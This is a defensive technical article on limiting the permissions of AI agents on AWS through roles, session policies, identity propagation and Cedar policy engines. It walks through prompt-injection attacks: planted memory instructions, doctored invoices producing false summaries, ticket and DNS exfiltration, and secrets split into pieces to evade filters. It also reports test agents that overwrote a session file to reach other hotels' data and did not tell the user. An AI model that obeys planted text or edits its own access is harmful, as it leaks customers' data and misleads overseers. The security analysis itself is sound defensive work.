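| Download other agents' images | Broken | Not broken, because every agent must fetch its own image |
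| Call other agents | Broken | Broken if it leaves that out |
| Run code under other interpreters' roles | Broken | Broken if it leaves that out |
| Read and alter other agents' memories | Broken | Not broken, because every agent uses a memory |
| Fetch the keys to outside services | Broken, except for the agent's own keys | Broken if it leaves that out |
| Plant instructions in the agent's own memory | Not broken | Not broken |

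No IAM policy stops the first step, because the metadata service doesn't check IAM policies. A network condition blocks the second step and every later step the attacker tries from outside, but not steps taken from the agent's machine. A session policy would have helped only if the stolen credentials were the ones it restricted.

The third step shows why administrators have to look at permissions together. Unit 42 found a memory identifier in another agent's image. According to Cornelißen, Zenity's researchers got such identifiers by listing the region's log groups, with the permission `logs:DescribeLogGroups`. A team that read Unit 42's report and restricted only the images would have left the identifiers exposed through the log groups. If the role allows access only to the agent's own memory, the agent can't use other identifiers to reach other agents' memories.

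The last row describes the most persistent problem. Zenity's researchers wrote entries into other agents' long-term memories that told each agent to consult an address the researchers controlled before every answer and follow the instructions there. Such an entry stays until someone finds it. A narrow role keeps an attacker out of other agents' memories, but it can't stop a compromised agent from writing to its own, because the agent's job requires that.

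AWS's eventual fix was similar to the middle column. When Zenity checked the default role on 29 September 2026, an agent could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or use the secrets service, and AWS had narrowed other permissions. A company could also put sensitive agents in separate accounts, since the access that Zenity reported did not extend beyond a single account.

### Why roles stay too broad

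The support assistant is an easy case because its job never changes. Hartman points out that an agent may need to read a database for one task and write to a deployment system for the next. A fixed role has to cover both, so it allows more than either task requires. If an agent takes open-ended requests, no one can write a complete list of its tasks to base the role on.

AWS advises customers to start with restrictive policies and use CloudTrail's record of what the agent does to refine them. But by default CloudTrail doesn't log "data events", which include reading or writing a file in S3, invoking a function, and calls made through AWS's MCP servers. Customers have to choose to log these. Of the support assistant's four original permissions, the default log would show only the use of the secret.

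Even a complete log misses rare tasks. If a task comes up at random *r* times a day on average, the chance that it doesn't occur at all in *t* days is

e^(−*rt*).

Ninety days of logs have about a 61% chance of missing a task that comes up twice a year. When the task comes up, the agent fails with an access error, and whoever fixes it may be in a hurry. Logs can also make a role too broad, because they record what the agent did rather than what its job required. If the agent looked through the wrong bucket during the trial period, or followed planted text, a policy based on the logs will allow it to do so again.

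Some permissions can't be limited to a single resource. A role that lists the buckets in an account needs a permission that covers all of them. An agent that fetches its own image from AWS's container registry first needs a login token, and a policy can't limit that token to one repository. The token does no harm by itself, because AWS checks separately which images the role may download. The bucket list is more useful to an attacker, who then doesn't have to guess their names.

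Roles also gain permissions when agents change hands. Sonrai gives a hypothetical example of an agent that answers staff questions about company policy. Another team reuses it to automate cloud infrastructure and adds permission to change the network. Nobody removes its access to personnel files, so any developer who can invoke the agent can reach both the files and the network. AWS describes the same pattern, in which an agent starts with read-only access and gradually gains permission to write and delete across several services. AWS recommends quarterly reviews, and Sonrai recommends a separate role for each agent and a review whenever an agent changes hands.

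Good measurements of the problem are scarce. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, the chief executive of Token Security discusses his company's finding that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" had never been used but still had working credentials. The interview doesn't explain how the company chose or counted the chatbots, and Token Security has a commercial interest in the subject. The figure also measures abandoned access, so it doesn't show what share of a working agent's permissions goes unused.

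Reviewing roles one at a time can miss the largest risk. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) reports a claim by the security company Skyhawk that its automated attacker went from a low-privilege role to full control of a customer's AWS organisation. Skyhawk says the unnamed customer had already trimmed its permissions, and that the attack chained together permissions that were each legitimate, without using any misconfiguration or excessive privilege. Outsiders can't check the claim, but if it is accurate, the first role could do much more than its own permissions suggested. A role's reach includes whatever it can get to through functions, interpreters and other roles, as with the support assistant and its ticket function.

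## What harm is still possible inside a minimal role?

The support assistant's role now covers two buckets and one function. The assistant can read uploads, write summaries and file tickets, and it needs all of these permissions to do its job. A customer who plants text in an invoice can still try to misuse each permission.

### What a policy can tell apart

AWS decides each request from the request context, the facts it has about that request. Write *c*(*r*) for the context of a request *r*, and *f* for the combined effect of all the policies, which turns a context into "allow" or "deny". For any two requests,

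if *c*(*r*₁) = *c*(*r*₂), then *f*(*c*(*r*₁)) = *f*(*c*(*r*₂)).

Suppose the agent's job requires request *r*₁, and a harmful request *r*₂ has the same context. Any role that allows *r*₁ also allows *r*₂, so blocking *r*₂ would also stop the agent from doing its job. A role can limit an agent's actions but not the purposes behind them, because a request's purpose isn't part of its context.

The argument applies only where the two contexts match, and an administrator can often make them differ. For example, the invoice that the clerk picked and another customer's contract are different files, so the single-task session policy described in the previous section can allow a request for the invoice and refuse one for the contract.

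Conditions on time help less. Credentials that expire within minutes limit what a thief can do with them later, but the hidden paragraph takes effect while the assistant is still using them for its task. AWS also evaluates each request separately, so a policy can't limit the assistant to one ticket per invoice. A condition on the user would stop the clerk from getting the payroll file through the assistant, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from following planted text while working for someone entitled to the file.

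An administrator can't write a policy condition that blocks false summaries and allows true ones, because AWS's policies don't test whether a text is true. Both kinds of summary come from the same role, go to the same bucket and can have the same file name.

An ordinary payroll program with permission to write salaries could also write wrong ones, but its code determines when it writes and how it calculates the amounts. An agent's code leaves many of those decisions to the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that a language model in effect "represents all possible programs at once", which makes it hard to write a least-privilege policy for one. The role may therefore be the only fixed limit on an agent, and the agent could take any action the role permits.

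Agents may also use permissions that a task doesn't need, even when a narrower tool would do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Some researchers want to narrow permissions much further than a role can. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to the tools an agent can see, each call and its arguments, the data returned, and any authority the agent passes to another agent. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) argues that permissions should last only as long as the current intent, not for a whole session.

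These proposals would make it possible to tell more of the harmful requests from useful ones, particularly where the harm depends on a file name or a recipient. But a person or program has to state the task correctly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns, in discussing one such system, that a task can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain a broader request than the user intended. Even a perfect statement of the task "summarise this invoice" would permit a false summary.

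### What the doctored invoice can still do

The table lists the remaining attacks on the support assistant. The last column refers to a session policy that covers only the clerk's chosen file and one summary.

| Permission | What planted text can cause | Does a session policy for the task stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read uploads | Another customer's contract enters the model's text | Yes |
| Write summaries | A false summary of this invoice | No |
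| Write summaries | False text in place of another customer's summary | Yes |
| Invoke the ticket function | A ticket that contains private text | No, but there is less private text to send |
| Invoke the ticket function | Hundreds of false tickets | No |

The paragraph can make the assistant read another customer's contract only if it names the file, because the assistant can no longer list the bucket. If the company names its uploads after the customer and the invoice number, some names will be easy to guess.

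A false summary may do more damage than a stolen contract. Suppose the invoice includes a disputed charge of €900, and the hidden paragraph gets the model to write that the company has already agreed to refund it. The assistant can no longer run the refund function, but the clerk may be able to. He asked for the summary to avoid reading the PDF, so he may rely on it and issue the refund. If the customer had made the same claim openly in the invoice, the clerk would have known that it came from the customer.

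The assistant also has no permission to delete files, but it can still destroy one by writing a new file under the same name, unless the bucket keeps earlier versions. Without the session policy, planted text could cause the assistant to overwrite other customers' summaries if the text gave the correct file names.

An agent can leak internal data by writing it to a support ticket that the customer can see. Cato Networks, a security company, demonstrated this on Atlassian's support-request tools, which agents can connect to through MCP. Willison summarises the attack in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*. An outsider, who needs no internal account, submits a support ticket containing planted instructions. When an employee later uses an AI tool on the ticket, the agent follows those instructions with the employee's internal access, and copies data into the outsider's ticket or alters records inside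 the company.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has a simple test for whether an agent is open to this kind of theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining these three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that an attacker could use to steal the data

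The untrusted content contains the attacker's instructions, the access provides data to steal, and the outside communication sends that data to the attacker. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. Willison counts a tool that loads an image as outside communication, and even a link that the agent offers the user to click, because the URL can contain stolen data.

He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found attacks of this type between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That suggests this route is often the easiest part of the trifecta to remove from a finished product. But a company that combines tools from different makers can recreate the trifecta itself, and none of those makers can fix that.

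A narrower permission is sometimes enough to stop data from leaking. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a scenario from the security company General Analysis in which a developer asks a programming agent to list the latest support tickets, including messages that customers wrote. The agent has elevated database access that bypasses the rules about who may see which rows. It can leak data by writing it back to the database. Willison notes that a read-only connection removes this route, though he still considers the risk enormous. The support assistant can't use the same fix because its job is to write summaries and tickets.

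The trifecta of private data, untrusted content and an outside connection is a test for whether an agent can be used to steal data. Corrupting data requires only untrusted content and permission to change something, so an agent with no secrets and no outside connection can still write a false record or overwrite a good one. To prevent this, the company would have to keep untrusted content away from the agent or take away its permission to write.

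Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tries to cover this by widening the third item. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these three in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. The support assistant has all three, and an agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

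Soon after Meta published the rule, Willison updated *New prompt injection papers* (2025) to point out that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe, although it can do harm without any private data. Meta might answer that such an agent has no access to sensitive systems, so its changes can't matter much. That answer depends on what counts as sensitive. If the summary bucket is sensitive because clerks act on its contents, the rule covers the false summary. But then almost every agent that writes something useful has access to a sensitive system, and any such agent that also reads strangers' text needs supervision.

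Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and says it does not cover lesser effects of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's response. For the support assistant, though, such misinformation could cost the company money.

### A harmless answer and a stolen key

When planted text makes an agent send data out, the user may see nothing wrong. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Egress means any route by which data can leave the agent's environment.

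The four eBay researchers built a small assistant on their own computers with one language model, qwen2.5:7b. They put a made-up secret in the model's input and had the user ask for a summary of a web page. The assistant automatically fetched the page, including metadata that readers normally don't see. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

The experiment varied in three ways. The instruction could be in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The assistant could reach the page directly or through redirects. The instruction could ask for the secret in one request or in four pieces, to get past filters that look for a complete key. Each of the 16 combinations ran 30 times.

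In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), at least one request reached the researchers' server. This happened in 238 of the 240 runs where the page contained instructions to send the whole secret at once, and in 185 of the 240 where the instructions were to send it in pieces. The assistant often made mistakes with the harder task of sending pieces. Its first request contained recognisable secret data in only 26.3% of those runs, compared with 96.7% of the whole-secret runs. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the server.

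In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's answer to the user looked harmless, so a company that checked only the answers would have missed nearly all of these thefts.

The researchers then tested defences on the easiest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Model tried to send data | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
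| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted destinations | 100% | 0% |

The list of destinations worked because ordinary code enforced it after the model had already been fooled. Filters that looked for suspicious words or random-looking text in the requests also let no data out, but the model tried to send data in only 23.3% of runs with the word filter and in none with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such text when a filter was active. But the filters they describe inspect a request after the model has written it, and the paper doesn't explain how the model would have known that one was active. These two results therefore deserve less weight than the one for the list.

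The leak rates are weak evidence about current models, because the researchers deliberately made the attack easy by using a small model, giving it minimal instructions and leaving the secret in plain view. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested no others. The much lower injection rates that Anthropic and Gray Swan published for leading models in 2026 suggest the opposite. The finding about harmless answers probably applies more widely, because an agent can do the task correctly and make an extra request along the way.

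IAM would not have stopped these requests, because they went through a general web tool to an outside server, not to AWS under a role. The support assistant has no web tool, so it can't send requests this way, but an agent that runs code may be able to reach outside servers in ways its developers don't know about.

### The sandbox that could still look up names

AWS originally said the sandbox mode of AgentCore's code interpreter provided "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust and Unit 42 each found that code in the sandbox could still look up the addresses of internet sites through DNS.

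A DNS lookup can carry data out of a sandbox. To find a site's address, the system passes the site's name to a server that the domain's owner chooses. An attacker who owns a domain can have the code put stolen data into the name it looks up, then read the data in the server's logs. The server's answer can carry instructions back to the code. BeyondTrust used this method to run commands inside the sandbox and copy files from storage that the interpreter's role could read.

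No role could have prevented the lookups, because a lookup isn't a request to an AWS service under the role's credentials and IAM doesn't check it. But the role did determine how much an attacker could steal. Unit 42 warns that customers who trusted the sandbox often gave interpreters stronger roles than they would have given ones with internet access, so their trust in its isolation made the flaw more dangerous.

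BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a first fix on 1 November but withdrew it, and told BeyondTrust on 23 December that it would change the documentation instead. It said the sandbox needed lookups to reach S3, and recommended a different network mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April.

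The sandbox could still reach S3, and Sonrai Security's *Global S3* shows that data can leave that way too. The sandbox could reach other organisations' buckets, including an attacker's. It could read and write a public bucket even when the interpreter had no role. An interpreter with no role can therefore still send out any data the agent gives it.

Sonrai Security calls this intended behaviour, not a vulnerability, and notes that AWS can't know which buckets a customer needs. AWS's *Resource management* now says that the sandbox has "limited external network access" and can use S3. S3 is in effect the only permitted destination, but anyone can rent storage there. To limit the sandbox to particular buckets, a customer has to run the interpreter in a private network and put a policy on that network's connection to S3.

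### When the harm comes later, or through another agent

Some planted text does its work long after the session ends, like the memories that Zenity's researchers planted in AgentCorruption.

Memory that persists between sessions makes a rule that counts risks per session harder to apply. A commentator on Meta's post, also under the title *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's document in one session and saves a note to its memory. In the next session it reads only the note, looks up private data and sends an email. Each session seems to satisfy the rule, but the stranger's text may have shaped both. A company could treat the memory as untrusted from then on, but every later session that reads it would already have one of the three risks.

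The support assistant has no memory, but its summaries stay in the bucket. If the company discovers in March that planted text has been changing them since January, staff have to compare each summary with its PDF to find the false ones. Restoring an old version helps only if a correct summary was overwritten, not if the summary was false from the start.

Suppose the company adds a second agent that answers customers' emails. It reads the summaries, looks up the customer's account and sends a reply, and its role allows nothing else. It never opens an uploaded PDF, so its developers consider its input trustworthy. But a customer can plant a paragraph in a PDF that gets the support assistant to include an instruction in the summary, and the second agent may follow it and email him another customer's account details. The second agent can read private data and send it out, while the untrusted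 content reaches it through the support assistant, so a reviewer who looked at the second agent alone might not see the trifecta.

Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack that similarly split the work between two agents in one product. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated it on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. Instructions in tiny type on a web page got the main agent to collect credentials and code from the user's files, then have a second agent, which operates a browser, send them to a malicious site. Narrowing the second agent's permissions would not have helped much, since it had to be able to visit websites.

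### The log names the role

An attack that stays within a minimal role's permissions leaves investigators little evidence. Even if the company has configured CloudTrail to log reads and writes of stored files, each entry records which role wrote which file and when, but not the text that led the model to write it.

AWS can add some facts about the caller to its logs. For one of its own agents, AWS says the log can record the identity of the employee who started the work with every call the agent makes. An AWS workshop teaches customers to tell an agent's calls from a person's by finding the marker that AWS's own MCP servers leave in the log. *You Can't Audit What You Can't Attribute* (2026), a newsletter from the security vendor Kiteworks, reports a Cloud Security Alliance finding that more than two-thirds of organisations can't clearly distinguish the two in their logs.

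Neither addition identifies who wrote the planted text, and the employee's name can mislead. If a finance manager asks for a summary of an invoice, and text planted in it makes the assistant read another customer's contract, the log will show that the assistant read the contract on the manager's behalf. An investigator who trusted that entry would question the manager and might never open the invoice.

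A narrow role makes some attacks easier to notice. The assistant doesn't need the billing password, so a single refused request for it is a strong sign that something is wrong. But the remaining attacks use requests that AWS approves, so they produce no refusals. Lan and colleagues had a clear signal in network traffic because their assistant never contacted the attacker's server in normal use. By contrast, the support assistant routinely writes summaries and files tickets, so a false summary adds an entry that looks like all the others.

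The company can keep its own record of everything the model read before each tool call and match it to AWS's log. An investigator could then find the invoice the assistant was reading when it wrote the false summary. From the record, the investigator could confirm that the hidden paragraph was in the model's input, but not that the model acted on it. To test that, the investigator could rerun the task without the paragraph several times, since the model may not give the same answer each time.

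## Can the agent be held to the rights of the person it serves?

An agent normally has the same role whoever is using it. If sales and finance staff share one agent, its role has to cover both departments' records, so a salesperson could use it to read finance's. Companies can prevent this with identity propagation, which means passing the user's identity along with each request so that the database can check that person's rights as well as the agent's.

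### From sign-in to database row

In August 2026, AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* set out a design for this. Its example is an agent that answers questions about customers for sales and finance staff:

1. An employee signs in through Cognito, AWS's sign-in service. A short function adds the employee's department to two signed tokens, an access token and an ID token.
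2. The chat application sends both tokens to AgentCore with the employee's question. AgentCore checks the access token's signature, expiry date and issuer, and checks that the department is Sales or Finance. If any check fails, it rejects the request before the agent's code runs.
3. The agent's code presents the ID token to AWS and asks to assume a second role, which can read the customer table. AWS checks the token and copies the department into a session tag, a label attached to the role session. It then issues credentials that last 15 minutes.
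4. The agent queries the table with those credentials. The role's policy compares the session tag with the department under which the rows are stored, and AWS refuses any request for another department's rows.

The department comes from a signed token, so nothing the model writes can change it. If planted text makes the model request finance's invoices during a salesperson's session, AWS denies the request. AWS also denies access if a configuration mistake leaves out the department tag. Mistakes are riskier with a session policy, because the agent gets more access if its code omits the policy.

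The agent's own execution role can't read the table, so someone who steals the role's credentials still needs a user's ID token to read it. But an attacker who controls the agent's machine could collect those tokens as people use the agent.

The protection is weaker for document search. AWS's search service, Bedrock Knowledge Bases, stores a department label with each document, and the agent's code adds a filter for the user's department to every search. IAM can't check that filter because the search action doesn't expose it as a policy condition, so the agent's role can search everything and only the code keeps the departments apart. AWS calls this application-layer enforcement and suggests separate knowledge bases, with IAM policies on each, where a company needs stricter isolation. The agent then has to search with credentials tied to the user's department, because if it used its own role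 for every user, that role would need access to all the knowledge bases.

Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* quotes AWS's claim that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". The claim holds for the database rows, but in document search it holds only if the agent's code adds the right filter every time.

### The support assistant with a customer's rights

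Suppose the company puts the support assistant on its website, where customers can sign in and ask for summaries of their own documents. It gives each customer a folder in the upload bucket and puts the customer's number in the ID token as a session tag. The permission to read uploads then looks like this:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-uploads/${aws:PrincipalTag/customer}/*" }
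```

AWS replaces the expression in braces with the tag's value, so a session for customer 4711 can read only the files in folder 4711. A matching statement for the summary bucket stops the session from overwriting other customers' summaries. The company also has to remove the execution role's own access to both buckets, or the agent could bypass the tag.

The clerks still use the assistant too, and they handle every customer's documents. Holding the assistant to a clerk's rights therefore removes much less:

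| What planted text can cause | When a clerk is signed in | When a customer is signed in |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer's contract enters the model's text | Still possible | Stopped |
| False text replaces another customer's summary | Still possible | Stopped |
| Another of the same customer's documents enters the model's text | Still possible | Still possible |
| A false summary of this document | Still possible | Still possible |
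| Hundreds of false tickets | Still possible | Still possible |

The third row matters when the customer didn't write the document. For example, a customer might upload a repair firm's fault description containing a hidden paragraph that makes the assistant read the customer's contract with a rival firm. The tag allows this because the customer is entitled to read that contract. Preventing it still requires a session policy that limits access to the chosen file.

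### Why the model must not supply the name

The session tag works because the customer's number comes from the sign-in. Many tools instead let the model supply such a number as an argument, and developers may try to control which number it supplies by giving it instructions.

Quarkslab, a security company, built a mock medical assistant to show why instructions aren't enough. John Doe, patient 1, signs in and can ask about his medical history. The assistant has a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's records. With a basic system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), John could get another patient's records by asking for them by number.

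The researchers then added a line to the prompt telling the model to access only the signed-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when John supplied a web page about a diabetes study whose hidden comment contained a request for patient 2's full history, the assistant provided the history. The fix was to have the tool take the patient number from the signed-in session. After that, the hidden comment failed even with the original, weaker prompt.

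This was one demonstration on Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would fail in the same way. The repaired tool's protection doesn't depend on the model, though, because the model no longer selects the patient.

Baig and colleagues built and tested the same idea on a larger scale in their organisation's hotel management system. Many hotels share its database. Each is a tenant, a customer whose data the system must keep separate from the others'. In a conventional design, the caller names a hotel and the server checks that the user may access that hotel's data. This is safe with an ordinary program, because its code determines which hotel it names, but planted text can change which hotel an agent names.

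In one multi-hotel system, no tool lets the model specify a hotel that the user isn't entitled to access. The server reads the user's list of hotels from a signed token, and code below the tools limits every database query to those hotels. This limit has to apply to every table in a query. The hotels shared a guest registry, and in the worst case 15.72% of the rows in one table pointed to a record that belonged to another hotel. A query that restricted only the bookings would have disclosed those guests' names and phone numbers.

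In the strongest version, the database itself rejects unrestricted queries. The production system uses a weaker version, in which all queries must go through one module of the application. Any code that connects to the database another way can read every hotel's data.

To test the tools, the researchers ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. The user was entitled to three hotels but was working in one. In some trials the user's message gave a plausible reason to fetch another hotel's figures, such as a comparison between properties:

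| Version of the tool | Trials with this pretext | Trials with an attempt to read another hotel's data | Trials that returned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names the hotel | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| The same, with an instruction not to read other hotels | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| The session determines the hotel | 56 | At least 24 | 12 |

The instruction worked every time, which is better than Quarkslab's result would suggest. But the researchers tested it only with Claude and the GPT-5.6 models, not with an older GPT model or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were much more likely to follow planted instructions in other trials.

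None of the 12 successes in the last row went through the tool. The successful agents could run commands on the test machine, where the session's hotel was stored in an ordinary file. Seven of them overwrote the file and five created a new one, and none told the user. The production system uses a signed token instead, and its server rejected all seven kinds of missing or altered credentials that the researchers tried. So the name has to come from a session that the agent cannot edit.

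Baig and colleagues call these results "leaks", although the user had the right to see data from all three hotels and, in the pretext trials, had asked for the comparison. The trials test whether a tool can restrict an agent to one hotel's data. The production system is designed to be less strict, and lets a session read data from any hotel on the user's list.

The same rule applies to other identifiers that pass through a model. Some tool servers give the model a reference to stored data, such as a shopping cart number, which the model sends back with its next call. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says that a server must not treat having such a reference as proof of identity, and should check that the reference belongs to the user named in the verified token.

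### Passing authority from one agent to another

A user's identity may have to be passed through several programs. Token exchange, an established web standard, lets a program trade the token it received for one that another service will accept for the same user. In AWS's example, the agent also needs data from Salesforce, a sales database that IAM doesn't control. AgentCore exchanges the employee's verified identity for a Salesforce token in that employee's name, and Salesforce applies its own rules about which records that person may see. The alternative is to give the agent a service account with broad access and rely on the agent's code to filter the results.

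When one agent hands work to another, each exchange can also remove permissions. Write *A*₀ for the user's rights and *A*ₙ for the authority of the *n*th agent in the chain. The rule is

*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ … ⊇ *A*ₙ.

If the support assistant sends a foreign contract to a translation agent, for example, the translation agent should get a token that lets it read only that file. Anyone who takes over the translation agent can then read only that contract.

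Without such a rule, the damage can increase when agents pass work to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as approved, because models generally aren't trained to question the authority behind an instruction. An agent that lacks a permission may be able to launch another agent that has it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a similar risk when one agent summarises untrusted content and forwards it to an agent with more privileges. Its test system connects four agents with signed tokens, each valid for one task and one use.

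In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular tools for building agents. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three limited delegated authority by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) limits it only partly, because it ties tokens to a particular server but doesn't require authority to shrink when one agent delegates to another.

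They then built a broker of about 160 lines of code that sits between agents and tools. At each step, it issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the agent that receives it. In 2,000 random simulations, an agent given the original broad token could perform all 8,100 possible actions. With the broker, a compromised agent could perform only the actions in its delegated task, an average of 1.5. The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

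These results show that the broker quickly and reliably enforces the limits it receives. But the simulation generated the tasks and no language model took part, so the results don't establish that anyone can state a real task as one or two actions. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the code.

Dantuluri and Sundi also report that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, but this claim seems too strong. They define the attack as one in which the agent is authorised but the use is not intended. A broker that checks only authority can block an action outside the delegated task, but it would not stop a translation agent that was tricked into writing a false translation, because the agent is authorised to write translations.

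Delegated authority should also end when the user's does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that checking permissions only at the start of a long task isn't enough, and that agents may keep running after their supervising agent has stopped. AWS's design has a small version of this problem. If an employee moves from sales to finance, an agent with the employee's old token can keep reading sales records until the token and any credentials the agent has obtained expire.

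### The Model Context Protocol's own confused deputy

MCP's documentation also has a section called "Confused Deputy Problem", which describes an attack involving a proxy server that connects many agent programs, called clients, to an outside service such as a file store. The proxy uses a single client ID with the outside service, so the service can't identify which client a request is for. The attack doesn't involve planted text or a language model.

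According to Model Context Protocol, the attack runs as follows:

1. A user connects to the outside service through the proxy and consents. The service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember that consent.
2. An attacker registers his own client with the proxy and sends the user a link that requests access for it.
3. The user clicks the link. The service finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
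4. The proxy sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and can then use the outside service as that user.

This is close to the case of Example Corp, which used one identity for all its customers, and the remedy is similar. Before it contacts the outside service, the proxy must get the user's consent for each client separately, showing the client's name and the access it requests. MCP's July 2026 version also deprecates the automatic registration that the attack relies on, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

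Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from passing the tokens they receive to other services. A server must accept only tokens issued for it and get a separate token for each service it calls. Otherwise, someone with a token for one service could use it at another, and the second service's logs would be misleading about who made the request.

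These rules apply only where a server checks authorisation, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes optional. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 public MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools with no authentication. The researchers who ran the survey tested 119 servers that used the OAuth authorisation standard and found at least one flaw in each.

Even a server that follows all the rules would accept the request triggered by the doctored invoice, because the request comes from the right client with a valid token.

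### When the user has too many rights, or there is no user

Identity propagation limits an agent to what its user may do, which can be far more than the task requires. In AWS's example, the tag identifies only a department, so an agent that follows text planted in one salesperson's session can reach every sales contract. In the hotel system, most users have access to only a few hotels, but some manage large portfolios, and an agent working for one of these users can reach every hotel in that user's portfolio.

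A user's rights should therefore narrow the agent's role and never replace it. If the support assistant worked under the finance manager's own login, it would regain access to the billing database's password, which the minimal role had taken away. The safe rule is another intersection:

reach = agent's role ∩ user's rights ∩ limits set for the task

AWS's database example follows the first part of this rule, because the second role can only read one table even if the employee is allowed to do more. Following the third part still requires something like a session policy.

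Access is harder to keep narrow during long tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that an agent's work may run for long periods and need more privileges as new information comes in. Under MCP's rules, a client that lacks a permission should request a new token covering that permission and all those it requested before. The client's access therefore tends to grow during a task instead of shrinking, as it would along a well-designed delegation chain.

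*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates two questions a system should answer before each tool call: who passed authority to whom, and where the content behind the request came from. Identity propagation covers only the first, so it can't show that the repair firm's paragraph prompted the request for a rival's contract.

Some agents run without a user. Suppose the support assistant also summarises the day's uploads every night. Nobody has signed in, so the assistant has no ID token and no user's rights to inherit. AWS's new service for giving agents their own identities doesn't solve this, because an agent's identity doesn't identify which customer the work is for. The problem may be becoming more common. In a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, cited by ITPro, 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in identities that don't belong to people.

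The company can still narrow the nightly job's access by running a separate session for each upload. A scheduler outside the agent's machine can start each session, take the customer's number from the folder that holds the file, and give the agent credentials for that folder alone. The company has to trust the scheduler to supply the right number, but planted text can't change it. This doesn't work for a job that needs every customer's documents at once, such as a monthly report on disputed charges. That agent has to be able to read the whole bucket, so text planted in one file can direct it to read any other.

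## Can a check on each tool call stop what the role permits?

Suppose the company lets customers follow their tickets online. The ticket function now takes a customer number along with the team, title and description, and each ticket appears in that customer's account. Customer 4711 uploads a fault description written by a repair firm, which is also a customer, number 5802. A hidden paragraph in the document makes the assistant read 4711's contract with a rival firm and copy the prices into a ticket for 5802.

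AWS allows the ticket because the assistant's role may invoke the ticket function. IAM checks who invokes which function but not the data passed to it, so no role can ensure that tickets go only to the customer whose file is open.

A policy engine can block a tool call that the role permits. Before each tool runs, this program compares the caller's identity, the tool's name and the arguments with written rules. It refuses any call that no rule allows. Because it runs outside the model, planted text that changes the model's call can't change the rules.

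### One rule for the ticket function

Cedar, AWS's open-source language for such rules, could express this one as follows, with made-up names:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-assistant",
  action == Action::"file_ticket",
  resource == TicketQueue::"support"
)
when {
  context.arguments.customer == context.openFile.customer
};
```

The model supplies `arguments.customer`. The code that opened the file supplies `openFile.customer`, which it takes from the name of the file's folder. While 4711's file is open, the role and the rule treat three possible tickets like this:

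| Ticket the model requests | Role | Cedar rule |
|---|---|---|
| For 4711, with a true description | Allows | Allows |
| For 5802, with 4711's prices | Allows | Refuses |
| For 4711, with a false description | Allows | Allows |

If only the customer number needs checking, the company can more simply remove it from the tool's arguments and let trusted code fill it in, as Baig and colleagues did with hotels. A policy engine is more useful where the model has to choose something within limits, such as the amount of a credit note. It also lets a security team set rules without editing every agent's code.

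### Cedar at AgentCore's gateway

AWS offers a policy engine of this kind for AgentCore. AWS released it as a preview in December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made it generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Customers write rules in Cedar or describe them in ordinary language, which AWS converts to Cedar. The rules combine as they do in IAM, and the engine refuses calls by default. According to AWS News Feed (2026), which summarises AWS's posts, the service also hides forbidden tools from the agent.

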